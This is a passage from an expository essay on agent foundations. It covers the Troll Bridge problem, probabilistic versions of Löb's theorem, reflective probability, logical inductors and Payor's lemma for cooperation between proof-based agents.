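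Demski doesn't object to the decision itself, since an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that this bridge is safe. He finds it odd that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up, when it should be unsure, and that it reasons as though crossing could make PA inconsistent. Eisenstat traces the problem to step 2, which reasons from the agent's action back to its cause, a successful proof search. The inference is logically valid, but to work out what would happen if the agent crossed, we should change the action and follow only its effects.

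Eisenstat built the example against another proposed repair, which uses proof length to tell genuine implications from spurious ones. If the agent's search stops at length n, the proof that crossing goes badly needs only about log n symbols. Any proof that crossing gives 10 must be longer than n, because the agent would otherwise find it and cross. Under this repair, the explosion counts as the real consequence of crossing because its proof is shorter.

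### Troll Bridge for an agent that uses probabilities

An agent that weighs risks ought to do better. If it thought there was a 1% chance of an explosion, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, compared with 0 for wading.

Demski's second agent calculates the expected payoff of each action, assuming it takes that action. This calculation is undefined for an action with probability 0, because it divides zero by zero, so the agent needs a chicken rule for probabilities. If crossing has probability 0, it crosses, and if not crossing has probability 0, it doesn't cross. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and wades if there is a tie. The troll now blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because crossing had probability 0.

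The agent's probabilities also respect logic: whatever PA proves has probability 1, and whatever PA refutes has probability 0. With X as before, the argument goes:

1. Suppose □X. Then the agent gives X probability 1.
2. Unless crossing has probability 0, its expected payoff is therefore −10, which is worse than wading.
3. Suppose that the agent crosses. It can't have done so for the expected payoff, so crossing must have had probability 0.
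4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So □X → X, and by Löb's theorem, X.

The agent is now certain that crossing means an explosion, so it wades. The size of the loss doesn't matter. The agent would still wade if the loss from an explosion were only 0.000001 and a safe crossing still gave 10.

Löb's theorem is about proofs, so it applies to this agent only through step 1, which assumes that the agent treats whatever is proved as certain. PA must also be able to prove that the agent does this. If a proof of X left the agent with some doubt, crossing might still have the higher expected payoff, and step 3 would not follow.

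A reader of Demski's post thought that a logically uncertain agent would escape the argument, because it could cross if it estimated a 99% chance that the bridge would hold. Demski replied that a proof is still a proof for such an agent, which would abandon the 99% estimate once it found the proof. The reader later objected that if □ means "provable in PA", the agent may not have found the proof, and if it means "findable by this agent", Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the agent can find only finitely many proofs. Demski pointed to Critch's bounded version of the theorem, but granted that the argument then needs extra assumptions, because a limited search may miss the relevant proof. This answers the objection for an agent that checks every proof up to a large enough length, but leaves it open for an agent that follows hunches about which proofs to look for.

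Experience may not help either. If an agent sometimes crosses at random, the troll can count that as a dumb reason and blow up the bridge then too, and much the same argument still works. Demski says that a logical inductor, a program that learns probabilities for mathematical statements through a kind of betting market, can do even worse. It may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops. Demski's post omits the derivation. A commenter on *Policy selection solves most problems* didn't believe the argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth really wanted to cross. Demski's answer depended on whether the market raises a statement to 100% as soon as someone proves it, which is also the premise in step 1.

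An agent that learns purely by trial and error, with no logical reasoning, can cross the bridge. If it starts out optimistic enough about crossing, it tries it, does well and keeps crossing.

### Whether refusing to cross is a mistake

The reader who gave the short version of the argument thought it was perfectly sane. Demski replied with a chess example. Suppose you see a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. You reason that only poor players put their queen in danger and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves, so you leave the queen where it is. The reader replied that someone with only evidence for the checkmate, rather than proof, might be wise to distrust the sacrifice. Demski conceded that a foolish-looking move can be a good reason to expect more foolishness. But it makes no sense to expect later mistakes if those mistakes are the only reason the move looks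 foolish.

Demski was willing to accept that the agent that acts on proofs may be sane by this standard. It knows in advance that it can never prove the bridge safe, so it has a reason not to cross that doesn't depend on the outcome of the argument. The agent that uses probabilities has no such reason, since it could cross as a calculated risk.

Others defended the idea that crossing would make PA inconsistent. One commenter compared it to seeing a ball stop and also keep rolling, arguing that this would make PA inconsistent too and that someone who isn't sure PA is consistent can't rule it out. Demski answered that PA does rule it out, because it proves that nothing both happens and doesn't happen. PA does leave open □⊥, a sentence about code numbers of proofs. For Demski, whether Troll Bridge counts against proof-based agents depends almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable for them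 to think they control whether that sentence is true.

Demski also compares the problem to the smoking lesion, a standard case in decision theory. Smoking is harmless in this case, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for, seems to recommend not smoking, even though abstaining has no effect on the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency corresponds to the lesion.

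Another commenter suggested that the agent's reasoning is correct for an observer but wrong for the agent. Someone who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. While deciding, the agent should consider only what crossing would cause. This seems the best account of the disagreement. X is true of the agent as its designer built it. Yet under either of the troll's rules, a program that crosses without deliberating gets 10, provided PA is consistent. The agent misses that 10 because it treats a fact about when it would cross as a prediction of what crossing would cause.

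Saying what the agent should use instead is much harder. One proposal was to let it stop thinking when a line of thought looks harmful. Demski objected that the troublesome proof is short, so the agent may find it before deciding to stop, and that an agent that stops very early has little reason to trust its conclusions. Removing the chicken rule would bring back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, and these arise much more often than situations involving a troll.

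In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski later proposed that an agent should stop deriving "what would happen if I crossed" from the probabilities it assigns on the assumption that it crosses. The two should agree in situations that actually arise, but could differ in hypothetical ones. An agent that had crossed many similar bridges safely could then expect to cross this one safely, even if PA proved X. A commenter worried that a troll might also count ignoring a proof as a dumb reason to cross. Demski accepted that the agent should not cross if it faced such a troll. Demski had not yet found a concrete way to construct the proposed agent.

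## What changes when belief comes in degrees

Most beliefs about unproved mathematics fall somewhere between certainty and ignorance. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) gives the example of the digit of π at position 10^100. Computing it would take far too long, but most people would give each of the ten digits a probability of about 1/10. They are unsure only because they can't work out all the consequences of what they already know, not because the digit is random. An agent that is unsure for this reason is logically uncertain.

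A program that meets an unfamiliar opponent is often in the same position. FairBot_k distinguishes only between finding a short enough proof and not finding one. Levine suggests that an agent may instead need some degree of confidence about what the opponent will do before any proof is available. Whether Löb's theorem applies to degrees of confidence depends on whether they meet the three derivability conditions.

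### The three conditions with probabilities

The sentence "the agent gives C a probability of at least p", written Bel_p C, takes the place of □C. We assume for now that the agent's probabilities are coherent, which means that it gives probability 1 to everything its theory proves, and that its probability for A is always the sum of its probabilities for "A and B" and "A and not B".

**Necessitation** causes little trouble. If the theory proves C, the agent is certain of C, and we can let it know this about itself.

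**Distribution** fails for any fixed threshold below 1. Suppose the agent gives A and A → B a probability of 0.9 each. This is possible if, out of ten equally likely cases, A and B are both false in one, only A is true in another, and both are true in the other eight. A and A → B each hold in nine cases, but B holds in only eight, so its probability is 0.8. In general, if A has probability 1 − ε and A → B has probability 1 − δ, B is guaranteed a probability of only 1 − ε − δ. These shortfalls add up over a chain of implications. If the agent starts from A at 0.9 and uses nine implications at 0.9 each, the guaranteed probability of the conclusion falls to 0. A PA proof, by contrast, establishes its last line as firmly as its first, even if it has a thousand steps.

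**Provability of provability** becomes a condition about self-knowledge. If the agent gives C a probability of at least 0.9, it must be confident that it gives C at least that probability. Coherence alone doesn't determine whether this holds. A coherent agent can know its own probabilities to any desired precision, but never exactly.

### Being sure of "if I am confident of C, then C"

The counterpart of □C → C is Bel_0.9 C → C, "if I am confident of C, then C". Let C be the statement that Yuan's digit is a 7. Suppose the agent gives C a probability of 0.1 and is 99% sure that it gives C less than 0.9. If it does give C less than 0.9, the first part of the implication is false, so the implication is true. The agent must therefore give the implication a probability of at least 0.99, while still giving C only 0.1.

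If confidence in the implication led to confidence in C, as Löb's theorem might suggest, this agent would have to believe that the digit is a 7 and, by the same reasoning, that it is an 8.

PA can't prove □C → C by showing that □C is false, because it can't prove ¬□C. But an agent can look up its own probability for C and find that it is low.

### Where Löb's proof stops

We can still try to translate the proof. Suppose the theory proves Bel_0.8 C → C, and use the diagonal lemma to get a sentence L equivalent to Bel_0.9 L → C. Suppose the agent knows its own probabilities to within 0.01.

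1. Suppose the agent gives L at least 0.91.
2. It is certain that L is equivalent to Bel_0.9 L → C, so it gives that implication at least 0.91 too.
3. Because it knows its probability for L to within 0.01, it is almost certain, say at 0.99, that it gives L at least 0.90.
4. The shortfalls are 0.09 and 0.01, so it gives C at least 0.90.
5. That is more than 0.8, so by the hypothesis, C.

These steps establish Bel_0.91 L → C. The next line in the original proof is L itself, but here L is Bel_0.90 L → C. That also applies to an agent that assigns L a probability between 0.90 and 0.91, a case the steps don't cover. Moving the threshold in L doesn't help, because the starting point in step 1 has to move with it. More accurate self-knowledge narrows the gap, but only an agent that knew its probabilities exactly could go on to derive L and then C.

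No other proof can establish Löb's theorem for Bel_0.9. Let C be ⊥. The agent gives ¬⊥ a probability of 1, and it knows that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1. So it can prove that it gives ⊥ a probability below 0.9, and therefore that Bel_0.9 ⊥ → ⊥. If Löb's theorem held for Bel_0.9, the agent's theory would prove ⊥.

PA has no counterpart to this argument. It proves □¬⊥, but it cannot derive ¬□⊥ from this, because it cannot prove that it never proves both a sentence and its negation. The agent can rule out the corresponding conflict in its own beliefs because it knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

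### How well an agent can know its own probabilities

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a precise version of "almost exact" self-knowledge at a workshop of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Tarski had proved that a language like that of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the group's result as a loophole in that theorem. Yudkowsky wrote in his announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, that the group spent the week proving that one version after another couldn't work, and didn't find one that seemed to work until the day after the workshop was due to end.

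Their language has a symbol P for the agent's own probabilities, so the agent has beliefs about P as well as about numbers. The reflection principle states that for every sentence C and all fractions a and b:

If a < P(C) < b, then P("a < P(C) < b") = 1.

Whenever the agent's probability for a statement C lies strictly between two bounds, the agent is certain that it does. Conversely, if the agent gives any positive probability to "a ≤ P(C) ≤ b", which includes the endpoints, then that statement is true. If it were false, P(C) would lie outside those bounds, and the agent would be certain of this and give the statement probability 0.

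An agent cannot satisfy the principle trivially by being certain of every statement about its own probabilities, as one reader of the announcement wondered. Its beliefs have to be coherent, so it cannot be certain both that P(C) is above 0.5 and that P(C) is below 0.5.

The principle deals with the liar paradox as follows. Let W be the sentence "you give this sentence a probability below 30%".

- If the agent gave W less than 0.3, it would be certain that it did. That is what W asserts, so it would give W a probability of 1.
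- If it gave W more than 0.3, it would be certain of that too, so it would be certain that W is false and would give it 0.
- So it gives W exactly 0.3.

W is then false, because 0.3 is not below 0.3, and an agent that knew its probability exactly would notice this and lower its probability for W to 0. Under the reflection principle, the agent doesn't know its probability exactly. It is certain that the probability lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it gives a 30% chance to the probability being slightly below 0.3. One of the researchers, replying to the reader who had asked about a trivial solution, compared this to programming, where nobody relies on two decimal numbers being exactly equal.

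Maurmann's blog post *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) applies the Santa Claus argument to such an agent. Let L be the sentence "if I give this sentence any probability above 0, then I am certain that Santa Claus exists". Suppose the agent gives L a positive probability. It is then certain that L's probability is positive, so it must also give a positive probability to "I am certain that Santa Claus exists". By the reverse principle, it is certain that Santa Claus exists. An agent that isn't certain of this must therefore give L a probability of 0.

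That makes L true, because its first part is false. The agent is completely wrong about L. It cannot correct the mistake, because it would have to know that its probability for L is exactly 0, and the principle lets it conclude only that the probability is below every positive number. This is an uncomfortable result for a theory of good reasoning, but a much milder one than having to believe that Santa Claus exists.

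The larger limitation is that the proof shows that such probabilities exist but gives no way to compute them. For each assignment of probabilities P, it considers the set of all assignments that give probability 1 to every true strict bound on P. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some P belongs to its own set. Yudkowsky warned that the result did not yet remove the Löbian obstacle. That would take a version that a program could compute, and a demonstration that an agent could use it to modify itself.

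### Prices instead of probabilities

A real program can't be expected to be coherent. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, arithmetic proves "if 1 + 1 = 2, then the digit is a 7". A coherent agent would therefore have to be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, without having computed anything.

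They replace coherence with a condition about betting. Their full paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), sets up a market with these parts:

- A theorem prover adds to a list of theorems each day. On day n it might list every theorem with a PA proof of at most n characters.
- Each sentence C has a price P_n(C) on day n, between 0 and 1 dollar. A share in C is worth $1 if C is true and nothing otherwise. We read the price as the agent's probability.
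- A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares in response to the prices. A program must be able to write out the strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. To value the holdings on day n, we consider every way of making sentences true or false that is logically compatible with the theorems listed so far.

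A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits. If the prices for "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 0.2, a trader could keep selling these shares and make an average profit of about ten cents on each. The prices therefore have to approach 0.1 if no efficient method predicts the digits better.

The prices can also rise before the theorem prover finds a proof. Suppose an efficient program writes out a sequence of theorems C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on. Then the price of Cₙ on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the theorem prover takes far longer than n days to prove Cₙ. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these shares cheaply and profit when the proofs arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with G. H. Hardy, who could learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

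Unlike the 2013 result, this one comes with an algorithm. Setting the prices is difficult because they depend on the trades, which in turn depend on the prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell otherwise, it would trade at every price, and the algorithm could not settle on one. The definition therefore requires traders to respond continuously to the price, with no sudden jump from buying to selling. Between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is then a price at which it does neither.

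As a reader explains in the comments on Yuan's post, the algorithm combines the efficient traders into one large trader and finds prices at which it makes no trades. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The large trader therefore makes no profit. The construction ensures that it would profit if any of its component traders could exploit the market, so none of them can.

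In the long run, the price of each sentence converges, and the limiting prices are coherent. For a sequence of liar sentences, each asserting "my price today is below p", the prices converge to p. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who owns an accurate brain scanner and asks how likely it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will assign this very claim a probability below 80%. As the time approaches, you lower your probability when you are confident the claim is true and raise it when you are confident it is false, until it is so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it below that.

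### The self-trust theorem

An agent can be sure of "if I am confident of C, then C" because it isn't confident of C, so that implication shows little about whether it trusts itself. A better measure is the probability the agent would now assign to C if it learned that it will later be confident of C.

Part of the answer is that the probability a logical inductor gives a sentence today is approximately the probability it expects to give it later. But this can also be true of an agent with no trust in its later beliefs. Suppose an agent gives C a probability of 0.5 and is certain that it will later learn whether C is true, then give C a probability of 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. The agent's expected later probability for C is still 0.5.

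One might therefore require that, for each p,

P_now(C | P_later(C) > p) ≥ p,

where the left side is the probability the agent gives C now on the assumption that it will later give C more than p. Garrabrant and colleagues show that this is slightly too strong. Let C be the liar sentence "I will later give this sentence less than p". On the assumption that the later probability is above p, the sentence is false, so a good reasoner gives it 0. The assumption hands the agent an exact fact about its later self that the later self will not have.

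The theorem they prove therefore blurs the test slightly. Let C₁, C₂, … be a sequence of sentences that an efficient program can write out, and let f(n) be some day after day n. Then

E_n[ 1(Cₙ) × Ind(P_{f(n)}(Cₙ) > p) ] ≳ p × E_n[ Ind(P_{f(n)}(Cₙ) > p) ].

E_n is the value the inductor expects on day n. 1(Cₙ) is 1 if Cₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is 0 if the later price is p or less, and rises steadily to 1 over a narrow range above p. For example, if p is 0.9 and the range is 0.01 wide, a later price of 0.905 makes Ind one half. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows".

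Suppose p is 0.9 and the inductor expects Ind to be 0.5, which means roughly a 50% chance that its later price will be above 0.9. The right side is then 0.45, so the inductor must give a probability of about 0.45 or more to the price being above 0.9 *and* the sentence being true. It therefore expects to be right in at least nine tenths of the cases where it ends up confident. The liar sentence no longer causes trouble, because its later price settles so close to p that the blurred test gives a value near zero, which makes both sides close to zero.

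This is trust in conclusions that the agent hasn't reached yet. An agent that must prove its successor's theorems true can't have such trust, because of the Löbian obstacle. But the inductor's trust is weaker than what that agent wanted, since the inductor expects to be right with probability p and can never turn its later confidence into a proof.

The guarantee applies in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is. *Logical Induction* shows that we could set every price to 0 on day 23 and still have a logical inductor, since no finite number of bad days makes unlimited profits possible. The algorithm is also very inefficient, and it makes no decisions, not even about which questions are worth thinking about. So the theorem shows that a computable reasoner can trust itself in this sense without contradiction, but it gives little assurance about the reasoner's next belief.

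### What Löb's theorem still settles

Suppose a logical inductor learns the theorems of PA. Its price for a sentence converges to 1 if PA proves the sentence, and to a value below 1 otherwise. Löb's theorem still holds for PA, so PA proves □C → C, where □ means provability in PA, exactly when it proves C. The price of □C → C therefore converges to 1 exactly when PA proves C.

If PA doesn't prove C, the price of C can't converge to 1, as a simple trading strategy shows. A trader starts with $1 and buys one share in ¬C when its price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. It spends at most half a dollar on the first share, a quarter on the second and an eighth on the third, so it can never lose more than $1. If the price of C converged to 1, the price of ¬C would go to 0 and the trader would keep accumulating shares. Because PA never refutes ¬C, all of them might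 still pay out.

When C is ⊥, □C → C is PA's consistency statement. Its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the inductor never becomes certain that PA is consistent. It does come to expect that any particular search for a contradiction will fail. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction in PA has f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches 1 as n grows.

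*Logical Induction* points out that a computable method such as the inductor cannot both have beliefs that are coherent in the limit and meet a requirement that the logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964. The requirement is that belief in any statement of the form "all numbers have this property" should approach certainty as more cases are confirmed. The best alternative is to assume PA's consistency explicitly, by conditioning all the prices on the sentence "PA is consistent". This gives a logical inductor for PA+1, to which Löb's theorem also applies.

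The inductor also learns to recognise its own prices, again with a small and shrinking margin of error. If it prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at about 0.1 on day n, it learns to be nearly certain that this price is below 0.9. It is then nearly certain of "if my price for this is above 0.9, the digit is a 7", even though it thinks the digit is probably not a 7. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a price above 0.9 isn't a proof. An argument that relies on proofs can still apply to the inductor, as in Troll Bridge, where the agent treats whatever PA proves as certain.

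### One solution or several

A Henkin sentence H is equivalent to the statement that H is provable in PA, and Löb's theorem shows that PA proves H. For an agent with degrees of belief, the counterpart is a sentence M that is true exactly when the agent assigns M a probability above 0.9. Maurmann wrote a post in response to such sentences, hoping to settle them with a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem.

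Under the reflection principle, an agent that gives M a probability above 0.9 is certain that it does, and so it is certain of M. An agent that gives M a probability below 0.9 is certain of that, and so it gives M a probability of 0. The agent is right in both cases, because its confidence makes M true and its disbelief makes M false. It could also give M exactly 0.9, but any change from that value would move it to 0 or 1.

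| Sentence | Equivalent to | What is possible |
|---|---|---|
| H | PA proves H | PA proves H |
| M | the agent gives M more than 0.9 | probability 0, 0.9 or 1 |
| W | the agent gives W less than 0.3 | probability 0.3 |

The same difference appears between programs. Let A be "agent 1 cooperates" and B "agent 2 cooperates". For two FairBots, A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A, and Löb's theorem implies that both cooperate. Now suppose that each agent instead cooperates exactly when it gives the other's cooperation more than 0.9, and that both agents have the same probabilities P:

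A ↔ P(B) > 0.9, and B ↔ P(A) > 0.9.

Both agents cooperate if both are certain of cooperation, and both defect if both are certain of defection. Neither agent has made a mistake in either case, and neither the agents' rules nor the reflection principle favours the outcome that gives each of them 2 over the one that gives each of them 0. Two agents that each assign probability exactly 0.9 to the other's cooperation would both defect.

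Barasz and colleagues attribute the FairBots' success to their positive criterion for action. The new agents also have one, since they cooperate if they are confident of cooperation and otherwise defect, but their defection can be predicted. PA cannot prove that a FairBot's search will fail, so it never proves that the FairBot will defect. An agent with probabilities, however, can discover that it isn't confident of cooperation and conclude that it will defect, which gives its counterpart a good reason to defect as well.

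A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* noticed the same freedom in ordinary games. If each player calculates the expected payoff of every action from probabilities that satisfy the reflection principle, and takes the action with the highest, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. The commenter also expected every Nash equilibrium to fit some reflective P, but hadn't worked through the proof. If that is right, two drivers choosing a side of the road could settle on the left or the right, depending on which P they used. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma these players would defect, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

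Even a single agent can get stuck in the worse of two outcomes. Another commenter described a choice between a sure 5 and a gamble that pays 10 unless a sentence G is true, where G is "I give this sentence a probability less than 0.1". The agent gives G a probability of exactly 0.1, so the gamble should have an expected value of 9. But if the agent is certain it will take the sure 5, it gives taking the gamble a probability of 0, and the principle puts almost no limits on what it believes would happen if it did. It could believe that G would probably be true in that case. It would then value the gamble at less than 5 and take the sure 5, as it expected.

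Logical inductors do not seem to escape this either. Suppose two copies of an agent play a Prisoner's Dilemma each day, and each copy cooperates if its price that day for "the other copy cooperates" is above 0.9. Since the copies do the same thing, the sentence they are pricing is a version of M. If the price is 1 every day, the copies always cooperate, so each share costs a dollar and pays a dollar. If the price is 0 every day, they always defect, so each share costs and pays nothing. Traders break even in both cases, so the ban on exploitation rules out neither price.

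Trading makes prices between 0 and 1 unstable by pushing them away from the 0.9 threshold. Just above 0.9, the copies cooperate and a buyer gains almost ten cents a share, which pushes the price up. Just below 0.9, they defect and a seller gains almost ninety cents a share, which pushes the price down. For liar sentences, trading instead pushes the price towards the threshold. The inductor's early prices could therefore decide whether the copies end up cooperating, and the definition of a logical inductor doesn't constrain its prices on any finite number of early days.

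An agent that relies on confidence instead of proof can do better when its opponent is too complicated to analyse. FairBot_k defects if it finds no short proof, whereas an inductor can learn from a pattern in how such programs behave. But relying on confidence is less safe, because an agent that requires only 90% confidence will sometimes cooperate with a defector, which FairBot never does if its theory is sound. Against DefectBot, the agent can make this mistake on only finitely many days, because PA refutes "DefectBot cooperates" and the probability the inductor assigns to that sentence goes to 0.

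If agents with degrees of belief follow the rule "cooperate if confident that the other will", they need some other reason to start out expecting cooperation. A different rule, based on a probabilistic version of Payor's lemma, can still guarantee that they cooperate.

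## Cooperation without Löb's theorem

Two agents that cooperate when they are confident of each other's cooperation can still both defect, because confidence that the other will defect is also self-fulfilling. A lemma by James Payor suggests a rule that excludes this outcome. Programs can also run each other's code instead of using proofs, provided that something stops them from simulating each other forever.

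### Payor's lemma

**Payor's lemma.** If T ⊢ □(□C → C) → C, then T ⊢ C.

The proof takes six lines, as Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, sets it out:

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C → (□C → C) | an implication with a true conclusion is true |
| 2 | □C → □(□C → C) | necessitation and distribution, from 1 |
| 3 | □(□C → C) → C | the hypothesis |
| 4 | □C → C | from 2 and 3 |
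| 5 | □(□C → C) | necessitation, from 4 |
| 6 | C | from 3 and 5 |

The proof uses only two properties of □, necessitation and distribution over implication. Löb's proof also needs the diagonal lemma and the third condition, □C → □□C. Line 4 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so we could finish by citing the theorem, but Payor's stronger hypothesis lets us finish without it.

Payor's lemma adds nothing to Löb's theorem in PA. PA proves that □(□C → C) is equivalent to □C, so the lemma's hypothesis is equivalent to Löb's, and PA proves either hypothesis only when it also proves C. The two results can differ when □ stands for something other than provability. A comment on *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) reads □C as "C was true yesterday". If the days go back forever and a theorem is a statement that is true every day, necessitation and distribution hold, but the third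 condition fails because what was true yesterday need not have been true the day before.

Löb's theorem fails on this reading, because "if C was true yesterday, C is true today" holds every day even when C is always false. Payor's lemma still holds. Its hypothesis means that C is true today unless it was true two days ago and false yesterday. Suppose C is false today. Then it was true two days ago and false yesterday. But the same hypothesis, applied to yesterday, implies that C was false two days ago. This is a contradiction, so C is true every day.

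### What the extra □ does

Payor's hypothesis is (□C → C) → C, the formula behind the 2 = 1 puzzle, with a □ added before the parenthesis. Without that □, the lemma is false. For example, let C be PA's consistency statement, ¬□⊥. PA proves (□C → C) → C for this C, as an earlier section showed, but it doesn't prove C.

The proof fails at line 4. With the outer □, line 2 starts from □C, so lines 2 and 3 combine into □C → C. Without that □, we have only C → (□C → C) and (□C → C) → C, which combine into C → C.

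The two formulas also correspond to different ways of acting. An agent that cooperates whenever "if we provably cooperate, we will" is *true* would cooperate with DefectBot, as AssumeBot did, whereas one that cooperates when the implication is *provable* must first find a proof. Neither formula is a theorem for every C. The designer makes Payor's hypothesis a theorem for one particular C by writing programs that cooperate when they find a proof of the implication.

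### A second way to write FairBot

For two players, Payor's rule is to cooperate if it is provable that one's own provable cooperation would be met with cooperation. Let A say that player 1 cooperates and B that player 2 does:

A ↔ □(□A → B), and B ↔ □(□B → A).

Payor described the idea in a comment on Critch's first post about the lemma. Player 1 works out what player 2 is thinking, but assumes that whenever player 2 checks whether player 1 cooperates, the answer is yes. This stops the regress in which each player thinks about the other's thinking.

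*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* puts the rule in terms of betrayal. You betray me if you defect even though there is a proof that I cooperate. A fair player defects only if it can't rule out being betrayed. Two such players cooperate, by a short argument:

1. If B is provable, then □A → B is provable too, since its conclusion is. So player 1's code gives □B → A. In other words, player 1 never betrays anyone.
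2. By necessitation, □(□B → A). Player 2 can prove that player 1 won't betray it.
3. Player 2's code then gives B, and exchanging the players gives A.

The post's author found the usual FairBot argument hard to imagine from a player's point of view, since mutual defection seems just as consistent as cooperation until Löb's theorem excludes it. If □ is read as "yesterday", FairBot's rule, A ↔ □B, becomes "do today what the other player did yesterday", which is Tit-for-Tat. Two Tit-for-Tat players can defect against each other on every day of an endless past, but players who follow Payor's rule can't, for the reason given above. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* makes a similar comparison using possible worlds. Ruling out defection takes two layers of worlds for Payor's rule, and took four in the author's attempt with Löb's theorem.

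When □ means provability in PA, however, the two rules define the same agent. *Is there only one FairBot?* uses Löb's theorem to prove that A ↔ □(□A → B) is equivalent to A ↔ □B. Proving that the new rule is unexploitable requires □C → □□C, which the simpler argument for cooperation doesn't need. If A holds, then so does □A, because A is equivalent to a sentence that starts with □. The same principle then gives □□A, and applying distribution to □(□A → B) gives □B.

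Payor had hoped to go beyond Löb's theorem, but admitted in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) that the mechanism resembled it more than expected. A sentence X with X ↔ □(X → C) even gives a quick proof of Löb's theorem. Assume that T proves □C → C, and suppose X. Then □(X → C) holds, and □X holds too because X is equivalent to a sentence that starts with □. Together these give □C, and therefore C. So X → C is a theorem. By necessitation, □(X → C) is also a theorem, which gives X and hence C. This proof uses the diagonal lemma to supply X and the third condition to get □X, while Payor's lemma needs neither.

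### Groups

Critch's first post on the lemma, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), applies it to groups of any size and works through the case of three. Let A₁, A₂ and A₃ say that each agent cooperates, and let E be "everyone cooperates", A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ A₃. The agents may use different theories, as long as each extends PA. Write □_E C for "all three theories prove C". Each agent follows the same rule:

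If my theory proves □_E E → E, I cooperate.

If all three theories prove □_E E → E, all three agents cooperate. In symbols, this is □_E(□_E E → E) → E, which is the hypothesis of Payor's lemma with □_E in place of □. Necessitation and distribution hold for □_E because they hold for each theory separately, so the lemma applies. E is therefore a theorem, and all three agents cooperate.

Critch calls □_E E → E a statement of trustworthiness. It means that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it will. The agents cooperate if they verify that the group is trustworthy, and the proof shows that this is enough to make the group trustworthy.

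Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for this argument and about 18 for one that proves Löb's theorem and then uses it, hence the claim that the proofs are roughly three times shorter. With the theorem already proved, showing that two FairBots cooperate takes five lines, so the saving matters mainly to a program that has to find the entire proof itself. For programs that limit proof length, Critch sketched a version in which the inner □ refers to short proofs and the outer □ to long ones, but he had not yet written out the calculations.

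Payor gives two other constructions for three agents. In the first, each agent checks whether its own provable cooperation would lead both of the others to cooperate. To prove that this works, we assume that the third agent provably cooperates, which leaves a group of two, and then discharge the assumption. In the second, the group agrees on a process X that activates if it can prove □X → E. Each agent's code makes it cooperate if X provably activates, so □X → E is a theorem and X activates. Payor considers this the cleanest version, but warns that leaving all the checking to one process exposes the group to manipulation when the checking is unreliable.

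### Payor's lemma for degrees of belief

Confidence does not distribute over implication, because the doubts about A and about A → B add up. Demski noticed that the proof of Payor's lemma uses distribution only once, at line 2, where the implication is a logical truth and so adds no doubt.

*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, Demski's post of March 2023, therefore assumes only two rules about the agent's probabilities p:

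- If ⊢ C, then ⊢ p(C) = 1.
- If ⊢ A → B, then ⊢ p(A) ≤ p(B).

As before, Bel_0.9 C means that the agent gives C a probability of at least 0.9. The first rule gives necessitation: from ⊢ C we get ⊢ Bel_0.9 C. The second gives what *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* calls weak distributivity: from ⊢ A → B we get ⊢ Bel_0.9 A → Bel_0.9 B. The six lines then go through with Bel_0.9 in place of □:

If ⊢ Bel_0.9(Bel_0.9 C → C) → C, then ⊢ C.

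Demski marked the result "too good to be true?" because he wasn't sure that the assumptions were reasonable. The two rules are consistent, since giving every sentence probability 1 satisfies them, but that assignment isn't a reasonable model of belief. He therefore considered adding that refuted sentences have probability 0 and that p(A or B) + p(A and B) = p(A) + p(B), but he didn't know whether the larger set of rules was consistent. The agent's probabilities apply to sentences in the same logic it uses to reason about those probabilities, and this kind of self-reference has often led to contradictions.

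We can use the picture of successive days to show that the enlarged set of rules is consistent. The agent starts with any beliefs on day 0. On each later day, it gives probability 1 to every sentence that was true the day before, and 0 to every other sentence. A sentence about the agent's own probabilities can be true one day and false the next, but the truths of arithmetic never change. If a theorem is true from some day onward, the statement that it has probability 1 is true from the following day onward. The other rules also lead only to sentences that are true from some day onward, so we can't derive a contradiction. These beliefs are crude, since the agent is certain about every sentence after day 0, but they are enough for the proof.

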